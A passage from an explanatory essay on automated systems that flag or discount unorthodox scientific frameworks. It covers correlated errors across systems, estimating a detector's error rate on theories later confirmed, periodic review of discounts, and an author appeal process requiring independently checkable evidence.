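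The loop is worse if every system makes the same mistakes. If ten search systems each flagged a different 10% of sound frameworks, nearly all the frameworks would still be visible somewhere. But if all ten relied on the same blacklist or language model, the same frameworks would disappear from every system.

Visibility can also help an empty framework, as happened when bixonimania reached a medical journal, so showing everything is not a solution. The lower threshold for an attributed mention lets readers find a theory like H before anyone has confirmed it.

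Randomly auditing 1% of the 8,920 flagged frameworks would mean reading 89, with only about a 10% chance of finding a sound one. Developers would learn more by running the detector on 100 unorthodox theories that later passed independent tests, using only documents available before those tests. If it flagged ten of them, they could estimate its error rate to within about six percentage points. The theories would need to be recent, because every current model's training data includes the outcomes of older cases such as continental drift.

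Periodic review would let the system update a discount when the evidence for a theory changes. The system could store the date and reason for each discount, such as "no outside test found, March 2026", then repeat the search every year or whenever a new group cites the work. Each new search can start by looking for the evidence recorded as missing.

Authors should also have a way to appeal. Yates could point to his calculations, and H's authors to the laboratory's report. But F's author could produce a hundred appeals in an afternoon, and another paper on tessic drift should not be enough to reopen the case. An appeal should have to include something the system can check independently, such as an outside test, raw data or a proof that compiles.
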